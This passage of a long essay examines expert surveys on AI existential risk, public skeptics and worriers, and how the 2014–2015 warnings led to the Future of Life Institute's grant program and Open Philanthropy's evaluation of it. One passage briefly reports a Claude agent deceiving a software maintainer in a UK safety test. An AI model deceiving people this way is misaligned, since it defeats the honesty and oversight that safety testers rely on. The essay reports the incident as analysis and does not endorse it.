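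Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk alarmist. He had surveyed 300 leading researchers, and most thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. He wanted governments to regulate "the stupid AI we have today", such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, but he wasn't too worried about superintelligence, because a healthy research community was already working on safeguards and would probably have them ready in time. This is an odd reason to dismiss the warnings, since Hawking had asked for exactly that research and somebody had to pay for it.

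### Was it too early to worry?

Ng's argument depends on the claims that superhuman AI was very far away and that nobody could do useful work on its dangers until it was closer. Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, had already disputed the conclusion in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to start anyway because they thought making such AI safe would take several decades.

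If superhuman AI is *T* years away and the safety research takes *L* years, the research has to start within *T* − *L* years. If *T* is 200 and *L* is 30, as someone with Ng's expectations might suppose, the research can wait 170 years. If *T* is 35, it can wait five years, and if *T* is 12, it is already 18 years late. Nobody knew *T*, so what mattered was the chance that it would be shorter than *L*. That chance can be worrying even if the best guess for *T* is much longer than *L*.

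Ng's better point was that the work might not be productive. No AI system in 2015 could deceive its operators in a sophisticated way, so researchers had none to study. Still, some early work proved useful. Christiano and his colleagues published their method of training AI from human feedback in 2017, and companies later used it to make chatbots follow instructions, although Christiano now calls it a temporary fix.

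Superhuman AI has not arrived, so forecasts that it is centuries away have not yet been proven wrong. But they look very poor in December 2026, now that AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Brooks wrote that a dangerous AI would need to understand the world, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have dexterous hands or other tools. The Claude agent that deceived a software maintainer in the UK safety test showed some of the understanding he had thought was centuries away, and it used software tools rather than hands. Brooks was a better judge of robotics, his own field. In November 2026 Robohub noted that a new report from AI100, a long-running study of AI, still listed robots and other AI with physical bodies as an open grand challenge.

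If Muehlhauser was right that the research needs several decades, starting in 2014 was already late. Ng thought researchers needed more advanced systems to study, and if he was right, they may have very little time between getting those systems and needing the answers.

### The first surveys

The views of a few famous skeptics and worriers don't show what the whole field thought. Researchers had tried to find out long before Hawking's article. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from about 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

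The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 and published a short version of the results in 2014. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. Respondents had to assume it would exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

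| Group | Replies | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% |
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% is a poor guide to what AI researchers believed. Two-thirds of the replies came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, and people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to think AGI is important. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7%, but there were only 55 of them. Among the 29 most-cited authors, a single answer of 100% would have accounted for more than three percentage points of the group's 8% average.

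The most-cited authors disagreed with Ng about the timing. Their median estimates were a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. They gave superintelligence a 50% chance of following within 30 years, while the AGI enthusiasts gave it 90%.

Some people refused to answer, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, who wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom worried that other skeptics hadn't answered either, so they pressed 28 of the people who hadn't replied, and three then did. Two of the three were in the group of most-cited authors and expected human-level AI sooner than that group's average, but three replies are too few to show whether skeptics were underrepresented.

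### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, sent 193 of its fellows a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

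Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and published the survey results under a headline saying that experts didn't consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell objected that he had never asked survey respondents about a threat. Russell had taken part himself and ticked "more than 25 years". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Dafoe suggested that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

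Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni's results fit Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, which had likewise put human-level AI decades away. In that survey, more than half of the most-cited authors gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

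The reply was right that the poll couldn't distinguish somebody who expected superintelligence in 26 years from somebody who expected it in a thousand, because both would have ticked the same box. But the poll did show that very few of these senior researchers thought superintelligence was close, which was useful to know when newspapers were running so many stories about killer robots. Etzioni answered that data should guide any discussion of the risk, and he apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

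### Thousands of AI authors

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the largest surveys to ask researchers about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 survey and compares its results with those from 2016 and 2022. The team invited people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

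*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how likely 1,321 people thought it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high answers. For example, ten researchers who answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 79% would have the same median and mean. A newspaper could therefore accurately report that AI researchers see either a one-in-six or a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, depending on which average it used.

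In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people at every task were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So about a third of all respondents expected things to go well but still saw a real chance of catastrophe, which is close to Amodei's position.

Researchers were also divided on Good's intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for it was broadly correct. But the median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within thirty years. These estimates are much closer to a gradual transition than to the leap Bostrom feared.

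In 2022 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, they moved the date to 2047. Even the later forecasts may have been too cautious. Solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, was among the few tasks the researchers thought would probably take more than ten years. AI helped prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in three.

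### How wording and silence change the numbers

Small changes in wording can move these forecasts by decades. The survey asked some people when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do so in every *occupation*. The forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks. In another comparison, respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of machines mastering every task gave a date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

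The extinction results were steadier. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. That is a large difference, but a substantial share was seriously worried under every wording. The question with the median of 5% combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so that figure is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

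Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume human-level AI would be built. Asking what would happen if such machines existed is reasonable, but people who repeat the answers often leave out that condition. The question with the median of 5% asks only about future advances in AI, so his complaint about that assumption doesn't apply to it.

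Nonresponse is a bigger problem, because only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Suppose 40% of those who did gave extinction at least a 10% chance. The true share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the others would have given that answer, to about 92%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but if the others were half as likely to give that answer, the share would be about 23%.

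Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This makes it less likely that, for example, the sample had too many people from one country. But within each country, worried researchers could still have been more likely to reply.

Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience nearly the same question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average answer of 50.5%. The date and some of the wording also differed, but people who go to an evening event about extinction are clearly not typical. AI researchers who open an email about the future of AI are probably atypical in the same way, but less so. Dreyfus and Dietterich refused to take part because they were skeptical, so the published figures probably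 overstate concern somewhat. Non-response can also distort the forecast dates, because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns, surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve.

### Do skeptics know the arguments?

For a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

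Many of the AI researchers surveyed were barely familiar with the arguments. About 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek survival and resources. Those who knew less tended to worry less. Among people unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 41% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well.

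Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. That may be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it. People already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so concern may lead to familiarity. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that also funded the study, and they naturally knew the vocabulary and rejected the off-switch argument. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also modest, at −0.23, so knowing the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

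The study also included an experiment in which participants read a randomly assigned passage by Russell, Bill Joy or the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, or from an ordinary news story about AI. If ignorance were the main reason for skepticism, the arguments should have changed some minds, but their effects were too small to distinguish from chance. However, participants could learn only a little from a five-minute passage, and only 87 of them reached this part of the study.

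### Newer surveys

A University College London survey seems at first to contradict Grace's. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed replies from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. In reply to an open-ended question about what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Most (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

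The team thinks Grace's survey hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns by asking them for a probability of extinction. An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but it measures what comes to mind first rather than what people think is possible. A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI ends humanity in fifty years and still worry most about fake videos in the next election. The team also counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, although losing control of AI is the main route to extinction that Bostrom and Russell describe.

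Non-response is even more severe here. The reported 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started the survey, but the final analysis covered only 4,260 people, about 4% of the 99,516 the team invited.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 AAAI members, in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. AI researchers seem less likely than the public to be indifferent to the technology and more likely to have mixed feelings about it.

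The Forecasting Research Institute uses a better method for questions about the future. It repeatedly surveys the same AI experts, alongside "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing. In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

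The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Ng and Musk may therefore have disagreed partly about speed. Two researchers can agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still disagree about whether to worry now, because one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress.

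By 2026 many people inside the leading companies expected rapid progress. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees signed in July, warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. In September Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that prominent figures in the field had backed a warning about extinction. Petitions don't show how many colleagues declined to sign, but in November Sandle (2026) described a survey of AI researchers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of those questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development, which none of the researchers who answered Musk in 2017 had called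 for.

### "Expanding experts"

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos (2019) examines statements about AI by "expanding experts", people who are eminent in one field and speak with authority in another. Hawking is an obvious example. Galanos follows these statements through the press from 2014 to 2018, when the best-known warnings came mostly from outside the field, and traces their effect on government policy documents in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galanos finds that AI experts were largely absent from these debates and recommends that governments include them.

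This is a serious criticism of how policymakers chose whom to listen to. An official who can't judge an argument about machine goals will naturally rely on the speaker's reputation, and Hawking's came from his work on black holes. But the criticism doesn't apply to the argument itself, whose merits don't depend on who made it. A mention in a policy document also doesn't show that the policy would have been different without it.

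Some AI researchers shared these concerns. Russell co-wrote the 2014 article with Hawking, although The Independent gave Hawking most of the attention. In 2015, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded to the claim that only outsiders were worried, arguing that leading AI researchers had raised the problem from the beginning. Dafoe and Russell mention Turing, Good, the field's co-founder Marvin Minsky, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who described the problem of badly chosen objectives in 1960.

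After Hinton and Bengio began warning about superhuman AI in 2023, nobody could say that the fear came only from physicists and entrepreneurs. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos treats Hinton's public role as part of a contest between groups over what "AI" means and which risks count. Neural network researchers once avoided the term "AI", partly for fear of raising unrealistic expectations, and embraced it again when their methods succeeded. This account may help explain why governments listen to Hinton, but it doesn't answer his argument that a machine more capable than people would be hard to control.

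The London team makes a related complaint, quoted in Tech Brew (2025), that the range of researchers' views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". That was a fair description in 2014 and still is, although some of the loud voices now belong to people who invented the technology.

### Building AI and predicting its effects

Leading AI researchers disagree sharply about the risk of catastrophe, and differences in their knowledge of neural networks don't explain why. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same body of work, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of catastrophe as 10–20%, 20% and less than 0.01%, respectively.

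Predicting how a technology will change the world takes different skills from building it. An engineer in 1900 might have understood engines well without foreseeing suburbs or traffic jams. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Dafoe and Russell cite Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One such mistake proves little, since experts have also been right to dismiss many inventions that never worked.

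Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, which found no difference between experts' predictions and other people's. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That is a good reason to distrust people who say AI will soon take over, and an equally good reason to distrust his own estimate of centuries.

Müller and Bostrom's survey gives another reason to be cautious about researchers' predictions. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and only 40% chose artificial neural networks, the basis of every leading model today.

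People with a record of good forecasting may do better. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives median dates of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. By December the best models were often finishing tasks that long, though perhaps not 80% of the time, so the superforecasters' earlier date looks better so far.

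Being worried about AI doesn't seem to make people bad at forecasting it either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. Their median forecasts of 2025 scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But predicting next year's test scores is much easier than predicting whether humanity will survive, and no forecaster has a track record on that.

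AI researchers' views are more useful on narrower questions, such as whether training can produce a model that deceives its operators or whether anyone can reliably detect that deception, because they can test their answers and other researchers can repeat the tests. Whether governments would respond in time, or companies would stop if asked, is a question about politics and economics, where Hinton is also speaking outside his field.

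## How did the warnings of 2014 and 2015 lead to research grants?

The warnings led to research grants most clearly through the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose first project was the article Hawking co-wrote in 2014. In January 2015 the institute held a private conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter from AI researchers, and Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research. By July the institute had chosen 37 projects to share about $7 million. The Leverhulme Trust gave a larger sum, £10 million, to the University of Cambridge that December, but that grant's link to the warnings is much weaker because the Trust had invited proposals on any subject.

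### A conference without journalists

Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded the institute. *Future of Life Institute*, a reference article about it, dates the founding to March 2014 and lists Musk and Hawking as advisers. Almost everyone who worked for the institute was an unpaid volunteer.

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015. People who had worried about superhuman AI for decades discussed it there with people who were trying to build it. The organizers included senior researchers from Google and Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier. The program, reproduced in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had sessions on jobs, law and how soon human-level AI might come. On Sunday afternoon, Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn spoke in a session called "Intelligence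 explosion: science or fiction?", with Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the panel.

The institute let in no journalists and asked participants not to repeat each other's remarks without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI* notes that the institute didn't make the conference public until it was over. A professor who discussed the subject openly in 2014 risked appearing in a newspaper next to a picture of the Terminator, so the secrecy probably helped.

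Tallinn paid for the conference, according to CSER (2015), so a private donation helped to produce the public statement that came next.

### The open letter and Musk's $10 million

The open letter argued that AI had become successful enough for researchers to study how to make it "robust and beneficial" as well as how to make it work, and that they could begin immediately. A companion document listed research priorities. The signatories included DeepMind's founders and the heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. By the end of the year, more than 8,600 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

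The mild wording made the letter easy to sign. Someone who agreed with Andrew Ng that worrying about superhuman AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars could still want self-driving cars to be reliable. The signatures therefore showed that leading researchers considered safety a respectable subject, but not that they feared superhuman AI.

The institute announced Musk's pledge on January 15, ten days after the conference ended. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) gives his reason, which was that "all these leading AI researchers" were calling AI safety important. Musk agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. When the institute announced the grants that July, Kumar (2015) wrote in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that seeing such widespread agreement had moved Musk to fund the program.

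Musk was worried about AI long before anyone signed the letter, so the letter can't have caused his fear. He had made his remark about summoning the demon the previous October, and CSER described him as one of its advisers. The letter may have convinced him that there were serious researchers who would put the money to good use, and this reason for giving fits his words better.

Musk's explanation also reached the public through a press release from the institute he was funding. The institute was trying to win over AI researchers, many of whom disliked his warnings, so it had good reason to emphasize their agreement rather than his alarm. The explanation may still be true, but nobody outside the conversations between Musk and the institute can tell whether he decided to give after reading the signatures, during the conference or earlier.

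Musk's donation is an odd test of whether public warnings lead to funding, because he gave some of the warnings himself. Bostrom's work had influenced him before he spoke at MIT, and it could have led him both to speak and to donate. The letter most plausibly changed the timing of the donation and its recipients.

### Three hundred applicants for $6 million

On January 22, a week after the pledge, the institute issued a request for proposals, an open call for research projects on a stated subject (Kumar, 2016, *Grants Timeline*). Because the call came so soon, the planning had probably begun before the pledge was announced.

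The call for proposals in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) closely follows Hawking's 2014 article, including the lines about the biggest event in human history and an end to war, disease and poverty. Tegmark co-wrote the article and was the institute's president. The similarity is good evidence that the same small group was behind both the warning and the grants, but it doesn't show that the warning caused the grants.

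Applicants had to propose research that would make AI more robust or beneficial, not merely more capable. The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. It wanted projects that the usual funders, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, were unlikely to support. It didn't require applicants to have worked on the subject before, because it hoped to attract new people to the field.

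The competition had two stages. Researchers sent a summary of a few hundred words by March 1, and a review panel invited the most promising to send a full proposal of up to 15 pages by May 17. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially. The panel then ranked them by expected benefit per dollar, so a lower budget could improve a proposal's rank.

Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, but the institute had planned to spend only about $6 million of Musk's money in this first round. The demand shows that researchers were willing to do such work for pay, but not that $105 million worth of good projects existed, since people also apply for grants because they need the money.

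Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains an awkward condition on Musk's $6 million. The institute had to spend $2 million a year for three years. Most projects also wanted the same amount each year, and some would last only a year or two.

Suppose, for example, that the panel spends $1 million of the first year's $2 million on one-year projects. The other $1 million goes to three-year projects, which will cost another $1 million in each of the next two years. The institute then leaves $2 million of its $6 million unused, even though the panel has to reject good proposals.

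Because money was short, the institute also pushed applicants to request smaller budgets. It emailed finalists that a $250,000 proposal would have a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 proposal a better chance still. This spread the money over more teams but made a long application less worthwhile for a large laboratory. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly to blame, though it hadn't been able to ask those applicants why they withdrew.

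It also thought this might be one reason why the funded projects included fairly little work on deep learning, the technique behind every leading model today. In hindsight that looks like a serious gap, but a panel that wanted a variety of approaches had a reasonable case for dividing the money among them.

### What the money paid for

The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a center at Oxford and Cambridge to study policy on advanced AI. Stuart Russell received the next largest, $342,727, for work on aligning an AI's goals with human values. Other grants went to projects on autonomous weapons, the economy and the law, so the $7 million funded work on "robust and beneficial AI" in general, not only research on preventing a takeover by superhuman machines.

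Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to study what he called "unknown unknowns", meaning situations that an AI's designers never thought of. An ordinary system estimates the likely results of each action and picks the action that looks best, which may look best only because the system has missed something. Dietterich's system would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, allowing for gaps in its model, then choose the best of the rest. In unfamiliar situations, it would act cautiously and ask a person for help. Dietterich later refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, so the program did fund people who didn't share the worst fears.

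Owain Evans, then at Oxford, received $227,212 to work on a problem with Russell's idea of machines that learn what people want by watching them. Existing methods assumed that people always choose what is best for them. A machine that watched someone press the snooze button every morning would infer that they like being late for work. Evans wanted methods that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and bad planning, so that a machine could infer what someone was trying to achieve.

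Paul Christiano received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human supervisor would have told them to do, without asking the supervisor each time. Asking every time is safe but slow and expensive, while never asking is fast but risky. The project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists two difficulties: the system may guess wrongly what the supervisor would say, and the supervisor may not understand the task well enough to judge. Christiano was still worried about the second difficulty at the Hinton Lectures eleven years later.

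Some grants were very small. AI Impacts, which had not yet run its large surveys, got $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that this grant and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

The published awards total $6,704,830, an average of about $181,000 per grant. Bostrom's center received more than a fifth of the money, and without its grant the average was about $145,000. The median was $125,000, and ten of the 32 research projects received less than $100,000, the approximate minimum given in the call. Open Philanthropy later said that many of the three-year projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student.

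The Future of Life Institute's own grant totals differ slightly. It announced about $7 million in July and reported $7.1 million in its annual report, while its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion, but they show that such figures are approximate.

Thirteen of the 37 lead researchers who won grants appear in the photograph of the Puerto Rico conference. Their grants came to about $3.3 million, or half the money, and almost half of that went to Bostrom's center. The organizers had tried to invite the leading people in the field, so attendees could be expected to do well in a fair competition too. Even so, researchers outside this circle had reason to wonder about their chances. The other 24 winners don't appear in the photograph, which is evidence that the program brought in new people.

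### Why Open Philanthropy joined in

Open Philanthropy followed the program from the start. Its program officer Howie Lempel had attended the conference. In March 2015, the organization named risks from AI as one of its priorities. It saw the institute's call for proposals as the first to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and thought it important not to discourage good applicants.

After reading the first-round applications, Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that $6 million would not pay for all the promising ones. In about May they told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. They attended the review panel's final meeting in June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to pay for all the proposals the panel considered strongest. The money also helped with the awkward three-year condition, since Open Philanthropy could pay for the shorter projects. Lempel helped to rework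 the budgets of about ten other projects to fit the condition.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in unusual detail, including its complaints. The institute wanted Open Philanthropy's money as well as its advice, so it had a motive to make the applications sound good. It passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but when Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected.

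The people giving, administering and receiving the money also had many personal ties to one another. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began. The field was so small that some overlap was hard to avoid. To its credit, Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove the risk that friends judge each other's work too kindly.

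In explaining the grant, the funder's staff wrote about the quality of the proposals and the growth of a new field, not about Hawking or Musk's speeches. The funder had reached its own view of the problem, but Musk's publicly pledged donation clearly influenced the grant, because without it there would have been no competition to add money to.

### The evaluation of 2017

Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported that the 37 projects had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The institute supplied both figures. That is slightly more than one paper per project after a year and a half, which is respectable for research that was only halfway through. The workshop count means less because it includes workshops that a grantee only took part in.

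The number of papers is also weak evidence of how useful they were, so the evaluators gave rough opinions of the projects. They left most projects unnamed to avoid harming anyone's reputation. Several of the grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good with their money and careers.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's opinion | Likely to have happened anyway? |
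|---|---|---|
| 4 | Especially likely to help the field grow | No opinion |
| 9 others | Good enough that it might have funded them itself | Unlikely |
| 6 on policy and strategy | Probably not ones it would have funded itself | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| 8 by people or groups in effective altruism | A minor benefit from being in the same program as the others | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
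| 2 on training in reasoning skills | Likely to be valuable | No opinion |

These opinions cover at most 29 of the 37 projects. If they are right, up to 14 projects might have gone ahead in some form without the competition, so the program added less research than its budget suggests. Thirteen projects looked like clear successes or promising bets, which is a good result for a first attempt in a new field.

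The evaluators were far from independent, however. Daniel Dewey, who made many of the judgments, had helped the institute run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him. The institute's staff also read the evaluation before it came out. Dewey had low confidence in his opinions because he hadn't studied the projects in depth.

Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its $1,186,000 had paid for. When it decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects had ranked too low to be funded. That estimate is plausible, since it works out to about $148,000 per project, close to the average grant. Six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

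Yet it was no longer sure that these eight would have gone unfunded. In 2015 it had thought the competition very unlikely to fund the extra projects without its help. By 2017 it considered it plausible that the panel would have funded some of them by reducing other people's grants. In that case, part of the donation paid for larger budgets rather than more projects.

Dario Amodei's opinion may have mattered as much as the money. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to fail in the first round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy was willing to take most of the credit for these four, though it couldn't be certain they would have failed without him.

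Lempel thought the benefits were worth the money, but was less confident that they were worth the time he had spent.

### Old research under a new name

The evaluation left Open Philanthropy more worried that researchers would relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it. For example, a computer scientist who already develops methods for proving that software has no bugs could add a page about advanced AI to an old proposal, win $100,000, and do the same work they would have done with another funder's money. The field's budget would appear to grow by $100,000, but nobody would have done any additional work on safety.

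The institute's rules made this hard to prevent. They allowed research on near-term problems whose solutions might be first steps toward controlling advanced AI, and much ordinary work on reliable software fits that description. Excluding that work would have been a mistake, because some of the best ideas for controlling advanced AI may come from it. The useful test is whether the grant changed what the researcher did, which is rarely clear from an application. Open Philanthropy didn't estimate how many of the 37 projects had this problem.

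The same worry applies to every later total for AI safety funding, and it probably gets worse as the subject becomes more fashionable.

### From the open letter to a government agency

According to the evaluation, the open letter may also have influenced a much larger funder, the NSF. Hector Munoz-Avila, a program director there, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued that a new NSF call for proposals, on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, should include language similar to that in the institute's call. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell could influence government agencies more than it had thought.

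This account is better evidence that a public statement had an effect than the order of events alone, because it identifies a particular official and a reason for getting in touch. But Open Philanthropy presented it as its understanding of what happened, and didn't know whether the official's contact had anything to do with the grants program. It also didn't establish how much money followed, or whether the NSF would have funded similar research under different wording. And the letter that caught the official's attention was a statement by AI researchers rather than a warning by Hawking or Musk.

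Open Philanthropy thought a DARPA program on AI systems that can explain their decisions might be related to the interest and press coverage around the grants, but it was much less sure of this connection and had no specific information to support it. Engineers and the military have many other reasons to want such systems.

The evaluators had the same difficulty with the less tangible effects. They believed that the grants had led researchers in neighboring fields to think about safety and had made the subject more respectable. They also thought that newspapers had begun to describe the concerns more accurately. But they couldn't say how large these changes were or how much the grants had contributed to them. Since the competition would have gone ahead on Musk's money alone, they judged that their own contribution to such effects was probably fairly small.

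### The second round

In July 2015 the institute planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas proved most promising. The second round came three years later and was smaller. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced ten grants, all for research on AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists 181 applications requesting $47 million in total, so applicants received about 4 cents for each dollar they requested, compared with about 6 cents in 2015.

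The two rounds used at most about $8 million of Musk's $10 million. Headlines report a pledge when it is announced, but researchers receive the money over several years, and sometimes the total is less than the headlines suggested. Counting the full $10 million as funding for 2015 would be a mistake, because the institute spent $2.9 million in total that year, about nine-tenths of it on the research grants.

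### The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million

The Leverhulme Trust is a British charity that supports academic research. On December 10, 2014, according to *Picking Winners* (2015), it announced a competition for new research centers, each of which could receive up to £10 million over ten years. This was about a week after Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race, but the timing alone does not show that the Trust was responding to him.

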